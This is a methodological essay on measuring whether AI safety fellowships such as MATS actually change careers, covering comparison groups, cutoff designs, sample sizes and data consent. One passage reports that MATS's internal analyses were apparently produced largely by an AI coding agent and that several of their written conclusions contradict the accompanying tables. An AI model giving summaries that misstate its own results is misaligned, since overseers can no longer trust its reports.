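The first row is the most useful because it shows how much a comparison group changes the result. In it, 92 per cent of Impact Academy's fellows said they had changed their careers for the better, but so did 71 per cent of rejected applicants. At most about a fifth of fellows therefore seem to owe the change to the programme. Even that gap is uncertain, because if 18 fellows answered, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to 48 percentage points.

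Sixteen of the 30 rejected applicants did not reply, which adds to the uncertainty. Ten of the 14 who replied had changed their careers. The share among all 30 would be 33 per cent if none of the others had done so, and 87 per cent if all of them had. The gap between fellows and rejected applicants could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 59 percentage points, before allowing for chance. Searching public profiles would have avoided much of this problem, though it could not have shown what people thought of their own careers.

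Impact Academy also scored everybody's "expected career contribution", meaning how much good their career seemed likely to do. Rejected applicants scored 40 per cent lower than fellows on average. This is weaker evidence than the survey answers, because the organisers gave the ratings themselves, knew who had been a fellow and had spent six months getting to know the fellows. They also did not rate the rejected applicants at the start, so the fellows may already have been ahead. Impact Academy acknowledges that its assessment of the control group could have been much more rigorous.

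For its main result, the organisation did not use the control group at all. It estimated how far each fellow had progressed and multiplied this by the share of the progress that the fellow and the organisers attributed to the programme:

credit = (score after − score before) × share due to the programme

In its example, a fellow's score rises from 2 to 10 and 10 per cent of the rise is credited to the programme, which gives (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8. The total for all fellows was 22.8, and about four people accounted for most of it. The organisers credited the programme with around 50 per cent of those people's gains. The programme cost $229,726, or roughly $10,000 per point. If the true shares were half as large as people believed, the cost would be $20,000 per point, and the formula provides no way to detect the mistake.

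The second programme changed its approach after following up with its rejected applicants. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* is an account by the managing director of Leaf, which helps teenagers explore careers that do good. Leaf received 755 applications in 2023 for a residential course, the Changemakers Fellowship. Leaf and an outside researcher, Michael Noetel, compared accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones three months later, adjusting for differences between the two groups.

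The public account gives no effect sizes but describes the results as disappointing. There was some evidence of positive changes, though less than Leaf had hoped given what the course cost. Leaf's director guessed that the course had been only about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's residential course, and stopped prioritising residential courses. Three months is very early to judge a programme for people who have not yet started university, so the results are weak evidence about their eventual careers.

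Leaf moved to online courses instead, which cost about £250 per participant who completed the most intensive version. It judged these mainly on the number of applications, how strongly participants recommended them and whether participants said they had changed their plans. The switch may well have been right, because the online courses were so much cheaper, but it meant dropping the format Leaf had tested most carefully and expanding one for which it reported only weaker evidence. If funders react the same way, programmes have a reason not to look for a comparison group.

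### AI Safety Camp and a conference study

Of the 17 audited programmes, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The camp has organised research projects for newcomers since 2018, on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The assessors warned that it attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so participants who seem to have entered the field because of the camp might have done so without it. The assessors had no comparison group, so they could not measure how often this was the case.

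The auditor thought that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details. MATS's co-leader suggested instead that the camp had a stronger reason to commission an assessment because it had struggled to raise money. He also pointed out that MATS, the best funded of these programmes, tries to publish a lot of data. Either way, the existence of a public assessment is stronger evidence of a programme's need to persuade donors than of its quality.

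Researchers must also choose which outcomes to count. In an earlier exchange about the camp's record, a supporter argued that its organisers had never aimed for journal papers, and that most AI safety research now considered valuable first appeared elsewhere. If so, a study that counted only peer-reviewed papers would miss much of what both fellows and narrowly rejected applicants produce. The comparison would also be biased if one group were more likely to publish in journals, for example because rejected applicants stayed in university departments where journal papers matter for promotion.

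Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) came closer to a controlled comparison. They surveyed people who had attended EAGx conferences, which are regional meetings of the effective altruism movement, and people who had not. They then used difference in differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. For example, if attendees went from 5 hours of volunteering a month to 8 while the others went from 4 to 6, the method would attribute 1 hour to the conference, because attendees gained 3 hours and the others gained 2.

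As in the study of Howard Hughes investigators, this removes any fixed difference between the groups. It does not correct the comparison if the attendees were already becoming more involved, which may be why they went. The conferences' admissions process could have provided a comparison between people narrowly admitted and those narrowly refused, but Fodor and Tidmarsh did not use it.

### Grants to individuals

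There is no known follow-up of people rejected by the Long-Term Future Fund or for Coefficient Giving's career grants. It is also unknown whether either funder has kept scores for rejected applicants that a researcher could use, or how consistently its decisions followed those scores. Until both are known, it is unclear whether a cutoff study of their grants is possible.

Coefficient Giving has published more about organisations than about individuals. In a review of a call for proposals from careers projects, it noted that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their outcomes, and said it was considering an internal project to help set clearer standards. Such standards would be most useful if they also covered the funder's own grants to individuals and required grantees to keep records of the people they turn down.

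Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, gave other grounds for confidence in talent programmes in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025). He wrote that their return was surprisingly high when he examined the numbers, and pointed to rapid growth in applications at several fellowships and strong competition among employers for a small pool of qualified people. Growth in applications shows that people want to take part, and competition among employers suggests that another qualified person would be valuable, but neither shows how many fellows would have become qualified anyway. More applications usually mean more narrowly rejected applicants, which makes that number easier to estimate.

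Individual grants would be harder to study than fellowships, even with good scores. Fellows in the same cohort receive roughly the same thing at the same time. One grant might pay for three months of study and another for a year of independent research, so the average effect would describe neither well. A fund that considers applications as they arrive may also have no list of competing applicants to identify who was next in line. It would need to record the threshold it used for each decision, because a fund short of money in December may reject somebody it would have supported in June.

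### A shared database

Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons, which it describes as a "consent-first" way for organisations to share information about programme participants and job applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* also mentions a shared database, in development and not yet public, that would record why each applicant was rejected. It is meant to help organisations find good candidates whom others had no room for. Researchers could also use the records to see where rejected applicants went next.

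That information can change the result a lot. Suppose a fund narrowly rejects 50 people, and 20 of them get the same amount of money from a second fund. Two years later, the share working in AI safety is 12 percentage points higher among narrow winners than among near misses. With only the first fund's records, a researcher would conclude that the money raises the chance of staying in the field by 12 points. With both funds' records, the researcher can see that being above the line raised the chance of having the money from 40 to 100 per cent, a first stage of 60 points. The effect of the money is then 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points. The 12-point figure still measures what the first fund added, but the 20-point figure is more relevant to whether the field should have such grants.

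A cutoff study would need the database to include original scores and cutoffs, not just categories such as "near miss" or "needs more training", which each organisation might define differently. Programmes may hesitate to share this much about people they rejected, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* questions whether sharing even the category would comply with data protection law.

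A programme can also bias the comparison by waiting until after it announces its decisions to ask applicants for permission to share their data. Suppose a fellowship has no effect, and 60 of every 100 people on each side of the cutoff later work in AI safety. Nearly all the fellows agree to share their data, whatever they go on to do. Among the near misses, 45 of the 60 who stay in the field agree, because they hope that another organisation will notice them, but only 5 of the 40 who leave do. In the database, 90 per cent of near misses work in AI safety, compared with about 60 per cent of fellows, so the fellowship appears to make people much less likely to work in the field. Asking on the application form avoids this bias, because nobody knows yet who will get in.

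## MATS: a programme with detailed scores

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the only AI safety fellowship known to give applicants detailed numerical scores, so it is the obvious place to look for a usable cutoff. According to *Summer 2026*, MATS planned to place 120 fellows with 100 mentors that summer for 10 to 12 weeks of research. In 31 analyses from May 2026, MATS (2026) examined how it had chosen those fellows and how earlier ones had performed. The figures cover two possible cutoffs, one early in selection and one at the end.

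### Who published the analysis

The website with these analyses names no author or publisher, and MATS does not seem to have announced it. It almost certainly comes from inside MATS, because it refers to MATS as "we" and draws on application files and mentors' ratings that outsiders would not have. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, somebody called Sanyu rescores old applications. A staff page, MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, describes him as running the application process.

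The technical notes mention a file called CLAUDE.md, which programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding agent. An AI agent therefore probably did much of the work, perhaps including the writing. Several written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases it is safer to rely on the tables.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

The summer 2026 round had three stages. In Stage 1, a large language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short. In Stage 2, a model graded the remaining applications against fixed criteria, and MATS used the grades to decide who continued. In Stage 3, applicants chose which "streams" to apply to. A stream is a mentor or research group that takes fellows, and each one reviewed its own applicants and ranked those it wanted. The table gives the numbers from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

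| Point in the process | Applicants | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36% |
| Considered further by at least one stream, for example in an interview or work test | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |
| Put on the waitlist | 63 | 3% |

MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 of the 126 people with offers accepted. It counts 1,059 people in Stage 3 instead of 804, while the general description of the process gives about 600. The largest figure probably includes everyone who applied to a stream, regardless of the stage MATS had recorded for them. A researcher would first have to settle who was in Stage 3, because that determines who was on which side of the cutoff.

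### How MATS calculates the score

MATS designed its main score for the empirical track, which covers experimental research and which 1,683 applicants selected. The model grades research skills, three technical skills and soft skills, and MATS combines the grades as follows:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

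Relevance is 1 if an applicant's research experience directly matches the streams they chose, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant.

Suppose an applicant gets 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 1 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. Technical execution is then 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.1. If the research experience is directly relevant, the score is 1.5 + 0.735 + 0.3, or about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. If it is distant, the score falls to about 1.9.

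MATS chose these weights by judgment, as it notes in *Are the composite weights right?* That doesn't matter for a cutoff study, which needs a score that affects who gets in, even if it measures talent badly. The MATS score suits such a study because it is fine enough to separate applicants and a model produced it before any mentor had chosen a favourite.

### The gate into Stage 3

The first possible cutoff is between Stages 2 and 3, where MATS advanced the applicants with the highest scores. Many applicants fall on each side, but the cutoff isn't sharp. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides empirical applicants into fifths by score. From the lowest fifth to the highest, 16, 30, 31, 58 and 99.7 per cent reached Stage 3. These figures contradict the accompanying text, which claims that the lowest three fifths "essentially never" got there.

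Some low scorers probably advanced through another track, since applicants could select several. Somebody with a weak empirical score might have reached Stage 3 for work on theory or policy. Others bypassed the gate through special routes.

A bigger problem is that getting through the gate rarely led to a fellowship. Among applicants who did not get through, no stream ranked any of the 892 empirical applicants without a special route. This is close to true by definition, because 892 is the 1,683 applicants in the track minus the 791 who applied to a stream. Streams also ranked very few applicants just above the gate. The next table gives the results for the 575 Stage 3 applicants with a recorded percentile, from MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* The counts of ranked applicants are calculated from the published shares.

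| Tenth of Stage 3 applicants by score | Applicants | Ranked | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| 2nd | 59 | 4 | 7% |
| 3rd | 56 | 17 | 30% |
| 4th | 62 | 1 | 2% |
| 5th | 53 | 15 | 28% |
| 6th | 61 | 10 | 16% |
| 7th | 53 | 14 | 26% |
| 8th | 58 | 16 | 28% |
| 9th | 57 | 20 | 35% |
| Highest | 58 | 22 | 38% |

In the two lowest tenths together, streams ranked 15 of 117 applicants, or about 13 per cent. The first stage of a cutoff study (the jump in the chance of a place, not to be confused with MATS's Stage 1) is therefore at most about 13 percentage points. Suppose the fellowship raises the chance of working in AI safety two years later by 20 points. The difference between people just above and just below the gate would be

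20 × 0.13 = 2.6 percentage points

because the other 87 of every 100 people who narrowly passed the gate did not become fellows either.

Even 13 points is too high, because a ranked applicant may end up on the waitlist or decline an offer. Only 108 of the 189 ranked applicants accepted a place. If the same proportion accepted near the cutoff, the first stage would be about 7 points, and a 20-point effect would appear as a difference of about 1.5 points.

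Passing the gate also increases applicants' contact with mentors, which could affect their careers even without a fellowship. Streams invited 44 per cent of the people in the two lowest tenths to a work test or interview, or otherwise considered them further, compared with 1 per cent of the ordinary rejects. A mentor who reads a promising application might recommend its author elsewhere, and a good interview might encourage someone to stay in the field. If this contact alone raised the share who later work in AI safety by one percentage point, dividing by a first stage of 0.13 would inflate the estimated effect of the fellowship by almost 8 points.

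### The floor and the lowest fourteen

MATS describes the composite score as having a strong floor, below which streams almost never rank anybody. It lists this among its most robust findings and suggests rejecting applicants below roughly the 30th or 40th percentile of the Stage 3 pool, which it claims would not exclude anyone with a real chance. But streams ranked 19 per cent of applicants in the lowest tenth and 30 per cent in the third, and only the fourth tenth had a rate near zero. A floor at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table, about a quarter.

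MATS also puts the chance of being ranked at roughly 60 to 70 per cent for the top tenth of all empirical applicants, which is impossible on the published numbers. That would mean more than 100 ranked people in the top tenth, but only 97 people in the whole top fifth were ranked.

The 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced in the ordinary way provide a second estimate of what happened just above the gate. None of them was ranked, which would suggest a first stage of zero, but with only 14 people, the true rate could be as high as 23 per cent.

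The 14 who advanced are also an odd comparison group for the rejected applicants. Their mean score was 0.06, compared with 1.78 among the 892 people who did not advance. MATS gives the cutoff as 0.00, the bottom of the scale, which would have let everyone through, yet it describes a group with a mean of 2.12 as clearly below that cutoff. The 14 were probably candidates for other tracks who had also selected the empirical one, so their empirical scores had little to do with why they advanced. The published tables therefore don't show the actual cutoff, though the underlying files might.

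### Routes around the gate

Three groups could reach Stage 3 without passing on the main score. The first was 14 people who scored in the top tenth on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. The second was 133 people who advanced because a language model had recommended them for particular streams. The third was trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process. Of his 23 trainees in the round, 14 had failed Stage 2, and streams ranked 8 of those 14.

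MATS concludes that the CodeSignal route added clear value, because streams ranked 5 of its 14 people and none of the 14 lowest ordinary applicants. But those lowest applicants are the odd group whose mean score was 0.06. Streams ranked 19 per cent of all empirical Stage 3 applicants, which is within the CodeSignal group's 95 per cent confidence interval of 16 to 61 per cent. The CodeSignal group also had a mean score of 2.55, slightly above the Stage 3 average of 2.46. If they did fail the gate, something other than this score must have helped to decide who passed.

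A cutoff study should place applicants on the side where their score put them, even if they took a special route. Moving the CodeSignal and recommended applicants to the losing side would add 27 ranked people to a group of about 1,040, so nearly 3 per cent of those below the gate would have been ranked. The first stage would fall from 13 points to about 10, and could fall further because these applicants' scores suggest that many were close to the gate, where the comparison takes place. Leaving them out would bring back selection bias, because it would remove some of the strongest people from the losing side only.

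### Between an offer and the waitlist

The second possible cutoff is between applicants with offers and those on the waitlist. The first stage is large here, because 86 per cent of those with offers accepted. If nobody on the waitlist got in, a 20-point effect would appear as a difference of about 17 points, more than six times the difference at the gate.

MATS had planned for 120 fellows, and 108 people had accepted. If it filled the other 12 places from the waitlist, 19 per cent of the waitlisted applicants would become fellows, and the first stage would fall from 86 to 67 percentage points.

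Later rounds could reduce it more. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of the summer applicants had applied before. Streams ranked 15 per cent of these returning applicants, compared with 6 per cent of first-time applicants. Among people who reached Stage 3, they ranked 26 per cent of returning applicants and 15 per cent of the others. MATS writes that the gap narrows substantially at this stage. The ratio does shrink, but the difference grows from 9 to 11 percentage points.

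People who narrowly miss one round therefore have a reasonable chance of becoming fellows in another. They may not have to wait long, since MATS scheduled its next round for 28 September 2026 and is moving to three a year. MATS doesn't ask on its application form which earlier round a person applied to or how far they got. But it has given each applicant an identifier that links files from different rounds, so it should be able to find out.

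The ranking is harder to use. Each stream has its own list and its own cutoff between offers and the waitlist, so a researcher would have to combine the streams by counting places above and below each cutoff, as the studies of the Dutch Veni and US energy grants did. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers the 25 streams that ranked at least five people. The longest list had 24 names and the next longest had 13. Pairing the last person offered a place with the first person waitlisted in each stream would give only 25 pairs.

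The streams also judge applicants differently. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, interpretability streams, which study the inner workings of AI models, strongly favoured mathematics. Streams on AI control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. MATS also says that the control and oversight streams counted mathematics strongly against applicants, but its table shows a small positive weight. An applicant just below the cutoff in one stream could therefore be a stronger researcher than one above it in another.

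The correlations between each stream's ranking and the central score range from −0.60 to +0.88. This range is not by itself evidence that the streams disagree, because chance produces large correlations in both directions in such short lists. If the rankings were unrelated to the score, the 25 correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the actual figure is 0.42. This close match suggests that the central score predicts little of the order within a list, so it could not replace the stream's own ranking in a cutoff study.

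The 25 streams' rankings contain 206 entries for 189 people, so some applicants are on more than one list. Someone who narrowly misses an offer from one mentor may get one from another, which lowers the first stage again. A researcher would also need to check that mentors fixed their number of places in advance and did not draw the line at a natural break in quality.

Earlier rounds could add applicants to the comparison. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts about 7,000 completed applications over five rounds, with 878 to 2,210 in each. But the files contain actual offer data only for the two latest rounds. For the three earlier rounds, MATS used an approximate measure of who was accepted, which may be too rough to identify which rejected applicants were next in line for an offer.

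### How well applications predict performance

If two applicants have nearly the same score, chance should affect who gets the place more than talent does. MATS has some evidence on this, because mentors rate fellows on their technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from the application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in these ratings in three successive rounds. MATS summarises this as less than 25 per cent, though two of the three figures are higher.

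Even those figures overstate how well the applications explain the ratings. In the latest of these rounds, MATS appears to have used nine pieces of information to explain the ratings of 55 fellows. Nine columns of random numbers would have explained about 17 per cent of the variation. In the first of the three rounds, five pieces of information explained no more than random numbers would have.

The coding test was a particularly poor predictor of how mentors rated fellows. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen accepted applicant had a better test result than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the round. Among fellows, however, the correlation between test results and mentors' ratings was between −0.18 and 0.02. The main score was no better at predicting results on a five-hour engineering task that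 a joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream had set. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 among 87 applicants, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26.

MATS treats the coding result as strong grounds for dropping the test, but selection can produce much of this pattern. Suppose half the applicants are good coders, half have good research judgment, and the two traits are unrelated. Mentors give one point for each trait. Among all applicants, good coders average 1.5 points and weak coders 0.5. If MATS admits everyone with at least one of the traits, good coders still average 1.5, but every weak coder who gets in has good judgment, so weak coders average 1 and the gap halves. Ratings of fellows would then make coding look half as important as it is.

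It is easier to accept MATS's warning that "fine-grained ranking within the top quintile is largely guesswork", because so much depends on the mentor and the project. If that is right, a study could fairly compare fellows a few places above the line with waitlisted applicants a few places below it, and so use more than one pair from each stream. Checking this would require outcomes for people MATS did not admit, but mentors have rated only fellows.

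### Outcomes for alumni only

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes, including MATS, and found no published comparison group at any of them. MATS's internal data also lack a comparison group. MATS tracks publications and citations for alumni of several rounds in a file with 584 entries, none of which is for a rejected applicant.

The tracker does show how long a study would have to wait for publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of the 42 fellows whose latest round was 6.0 had published at least once after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 after about six months for the latest round it covers. A comparison of the summer 2026 applicants' publications would probably find little before 2028.

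MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 replies. In most rounds, at least 90 per cent of respondents said they worked for an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and recommends reading the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

The survey also asked what MATS had done for people's careers. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, from 32 respondents, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). But the written summary says that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. The fellowship might be helping people mainly by making them look good to employers, and the gap between skills and CV, 32 answers to 30, is too small to settle whether it is.

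### What alumni say would have happened

In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes more directly what would have happened without it, and 72 responded (46 per cent). MATS reported that 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened.

It is unclear which respondents the 78 per cent describes. It would be 56 people if it covered all 72 respondents, but only 68 per cent of them, or about 49 people, had published any alignment research during or after the programme. MATS presumably asked the question only of those who had published, in which case about 38 people gave this answer.

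The two words also cover very different beliefs. Suppose half of the 38 said "possibly" and meant a 20 per cent chance that the publication depended on MATS, and the other half said "probably" and meant 80 per cent. The average would be 50 per cent. Even if every alumnus had judged the odds correctly, the programme would then be responsible for about 39 per cent of the publications, half of the headline figure.

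The right comparison is with everything a fellow would have done without MATS, not with the fate of one publication. A fellow who works on a mentor's idea can truthfully say that the paper would never have existed otherwise, but might have written a different one in those months. When MATS asked the fellows of winter 2023–24 what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, 24 per cent mentioned doing alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 21 per cent mentioned a job at a technology company outside the field. Measuring what the programme added would require subtracting the research that the first group would have done alone, which the fellows can only guess at.

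Some alumni thought carefully about what they would have done without MATS. One thought that staying in an earlier engineering job might have taught them more about engineering. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme and wasn't sure whether the change was good. These answers are more informative than a percentage, but they still describe a path the person never took.

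The survey also found that 10 per cent of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent by one to six months. A study that checks only once, several years later, would miss this effect because the near misses would have caught up. To detect it, the researcher could search on the same dates for publications by the 63 waitlisted applicants and the 126 with offers, starting within the first year.

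## A pooled study of AI safety applicants, worked through

The 2026 audit of 17 AI safety programmes proposed a study that the programmes could run on records they already hold, without changing whom they admit. Researchers would take old application scores, look up what people just above and just below each cutoff were doing 18 months after the decision, and pool the results. Collecting the data would probably be cheap, as the auditor expected. Finding enough applicants would be harder, because even MATS put only 63 people on its waitlist in summer 2026.

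### Drawing the line

Each programme would list, in ranked order, everyone who reached its last stage of selection. Researchers would then number the applicants by their distance from the last person admitted, as in the Veni and US energy studies. If mentors keep separate lists, as they do at MATS, each list needs its own cutoff.

Waitlists make "the last person admitted" ambiguous. Suppose a programme makes ten offers, two people decline, and it goes down the waitlist until two others accept. The last person admitted accepted by definition, but nobody knows whether the next person on the list would have. People who accept may be keener on the field, so putting the cutoff between these two people would bias the comparison in the programme's favour. Putting it below the first ten offers avoids this, and the two who declined still count as above the cutoff.

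Researchers can leave out applicants who already worked full-time in AI safety when they applied, because the funding decision could not have affected whether they did. But they can't exclude anyone based on what happened after the decision.

### Coding careers blind

The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the secondary outcome would be publications. Researchers could find most of this information in public records, so the study would not depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. They would need to define "AI safety work" in writing beforehand, including whether it covers a doctoral student who studies interpretability or somebody still living on a fellowship stipend. If the stipend counts, a programme could appear successful just by continuing to pay its own fellows.

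They should also record the month each person started their first full-time role, since a single check at 18 months would not show who started sooner. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-leader, says the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety faster.

The people who code the outcomes should not know who was admitted. Since a LinkedIn profile often names the fellowship, one assistant would have to copy each job history and delete any mention of it before a second person coded the outcome. The researchers also need a rule for people whose profiles they can't find. Suppose 60 per cent of each group work in the field, but the researchers can find 95 per cent of fellows and only 80 per cent of near misses. If they count everyone they can't find as having left, they will record 57 per cent of fellows and 48 per cent of near misses as working in the field, and a programme with no effect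 will appear to add 9 percentage points.

The researchers would publish a dated plan before anyone linked applicants' scores to their careers. The plan would define the outcomes and set out how many places to include on each side of the line and how to handle applicants with missing data. One reader of the audit pointed out that a programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was flattering. Before they know their own results, programmes should therefore commit to taking part and to publishing them.

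### Permission to reuse applications

Fellowship applicants gave their details so that the programme could decide whom to select, and studying their careers is a different purpose. The auditor suggested that programmes either ask past applicants for fresh consent or document a "legitimate interests" assessment. Legitimate interests is a lawful basis under British and European data protection law that requires an organisation to weigh its reasons for using the data against the interests of the people concerned. For future rounds, the auditor recommended a checkbox on the application form.

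Asking applicants for fresh consent is more respectful, but it would bias the study because narrowly rejected applicants who have left the field are less likely to reply. Programmes could avoid that bias by relying on a legitimate-interests assessment instead, though each would need legal advice on whether its own case passes.

The auditor also wanted the analysis to use pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name. The coders would still need names to look people up, so the programme could give them names without scores or decisions, and give the analyst codes, ranks and outcomes without names. This would protect applicants and keep the coders blind. FWF's *Stepping Stone or Stumbling Block?* reports that the Austrian funder has already given the retest across six funders pseudonymised data on 15,366 applications. Fellowships are much smaller, so the study should not publish results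 for a single mentor's list, where readers might recognise people.

### When near misses get in somewhere else

Many narrowly rejected applicants will reapply successfully or join another fellowship. The same person may be narrowly accepted by one programme and narrowly rejected by another in the same month. The simplest rule is to classify each person as accepted or rejected by their first close decision, and to keep that classification whatever happens later.

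Dropping near misses who later became fellows, on the grounds that they are no longer untreated, again introduces collider bias. For example, if a fellowship has no effect, 50 of every 100 people on each side might end up working in AI safety. If 20 of the 100 near misses join another programme and 16 of them stay in the field, dropping those 20 leaves 34 of the remaining 80 in AI safety, or 42.5 per cent. The fellowship then appears to add 7.5 percentage points.

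Keeping them shrinks the difference the study is trying to detect. Suppose doing any fellowship raises a person's chance of working in AI safety by 15 percentage points, and 90 per cent of narrow winners and 30 per cent of near misses do one. The groups then differ by 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, and the study needs almost three times as many people (1 ÷ 0.6²) to detect that as it would to detect 15 points. A pooled study would at least have the admission lists of all the participating programmes, so it could report both the effect of the offer (9 points) and an estimate of the effect of a fellowship (15 points).

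### How many applicants it takes

The number of people a study needs depends on how much outcomes vary and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. By convention, they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which is called the study's power, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ effect²

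The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share who succeed. Nobody knows what share of near misses end up in AI safety. Assuming 50 per cent is cautious, since it gives the largest possible variance, 0.25. To detect an effect of 15 percentage points, the study then needs

2 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ 0.15² = 174 people per group

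The same reasoning gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would probably detect. For MATS's 126 offers and 63 waitlisted applicants, it is

2.8 × √(0.25 ÷ 126 + 0.25 ÷ 63) = 0.22

or 22 points. As only 86 per cent of those with offers accepted, the fellowship itself would have to raise the chance of AI safety work by about 25 points, even if nobody on the waitlist got in. Dividing the applicants makes matters worse. Among those who had selected the empirical track, MATS made 107 offers and waitlisted 40 people, and the detectable difference rises to 26 points.

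### Why a cutoff study needs more

These calculations treat the applicants as if a lottery had sorted them. A cutoff study has to separate the effect of admission from that of rank, and the two are closely tied, since everybody above the line got an offer and nobody below it did. In the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, the economist David McKenzie gives the resulting increase in sample size as

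multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the score and admission. The multiplier is 4 if scores are spread evenly around the cutoff. If they follow a bell curve centred on it, the multiplier is 2.75, a result that the Institute of Education Sciences' *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) traces to work by Goldberger in 1972.

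Both figures assume that the researcher uses all the applicants and that straight lines fit their data well. In practice, researchers discard people far from the cutoff. Deke and Dragoset used data from four education studies in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* and found that a cutoff design needs 9 to 17 times as many people or schools as a randomised trial, mainly because of this discarding. The table applies these multipliers to three effects.

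| Effect to detect | Per group, if randomised | Multiplier of 2.75 to 4 | Multiplier of 9 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 174 | 480 to 700 | 1,600 to 3,000 |
| 2.6 points | 5,800 | 16,000 to 23,000 | 52,000 to 99,000 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 | 17,000 to 25,000 | 56,000 to 107,000 |

If the fellowship had a 20-point effect, comparing applicants at MATS's earlier gate would show a difference of only 2.6 points, because passing that gate rarely leads to a place. With 2,203 applicants in a round, no study there could detect a difference that small. One reader of the audit gave 0.05 standard deviations as an example of a small effect that a study might miss, which equals 2.5 points on a yes-or-no outcome with a 50 per cent baseline.

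The required sample is even larger when crossing the cutoff doesn't fully determine who is treated. In McKenzie's example, a randomised trial needs 264 people in total, while a cutoff study needs 6,568 if its multiplier is 9 and crossing the cutoff raises the chance of treatment by only 60 percentage points.

Good data on applicants from before the decision can reduce the number of applicants a study needs. For one school-based design, the Institute of Education Sciences calculates that a study needs 39 schools if earlier data explain 70 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and 66 if they explain less. Pupils' earlier test scores predict later ones well, but fellowship applicants have no comparable measure, and MATS's application data predicted even mentors' ratings poorly.

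Researchers who have the real scores can use the software package *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026) to calculate the power of their particular cutoff study, so they don't need general multipliers. A programme could do this before anyone looks up applicants' careers.

### Whether the ranking near the line is noise

A pooled study could reach 174 people per side, enough to detect a 15-point difference, in about 15 months. This assumes that the audit's 14 separate organisations each run two rounds a year and contribute the five people closest to the line on each side, which gives 140 per side per year. It also assumes that chance effectively decides which of those ten people are funded. If the study has to adjust for rank, it would take three and a half to five years at the lower multipliers. Any usable records of past rounds would shorten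 the wait.

If there were too few applicants for a proper cutoff analysis, the auditor's fallback was to compare admitted applicants with near misses directly. This is defensible only if ranks near the cutoff are poor predictors of people's prospects. The auditor cites a senior researcher who reassessed the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. A half-point difference in ratings is therefore weak evidence that one person is more promising than another, though this is based on one researcher's hindsight.

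*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) reviews a study of 2,705 Australian grant applications that simulated the choice of different reviewers. Of the 620 funded grants, 59 per cent would sometimes have missed out on funding with different reviewers. But Wang also examined 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference had rejected, and found that those with the highest average scores attracted more citations than a random draw from the rejected pool. Reviewers' scores are thus noisy near the funding line but informative when applicants are ranked far apart. A window of five places is reasonable for a direct comparison among 200 applicants, but probably too wide among 20.

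Marginal Revolution's *Regression Discontinuity Works* (2018) describes a paper that checked cutoff estimates against randomised results at the same cutoff in 15 studies, and reports that the estimates did very well. The main weakness of a small cutoff study is its wide margin of error.

### The few fellows who may matter most

ML4Good believes the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of applicants near the cutoff would leave them out, because they were usually far above it.

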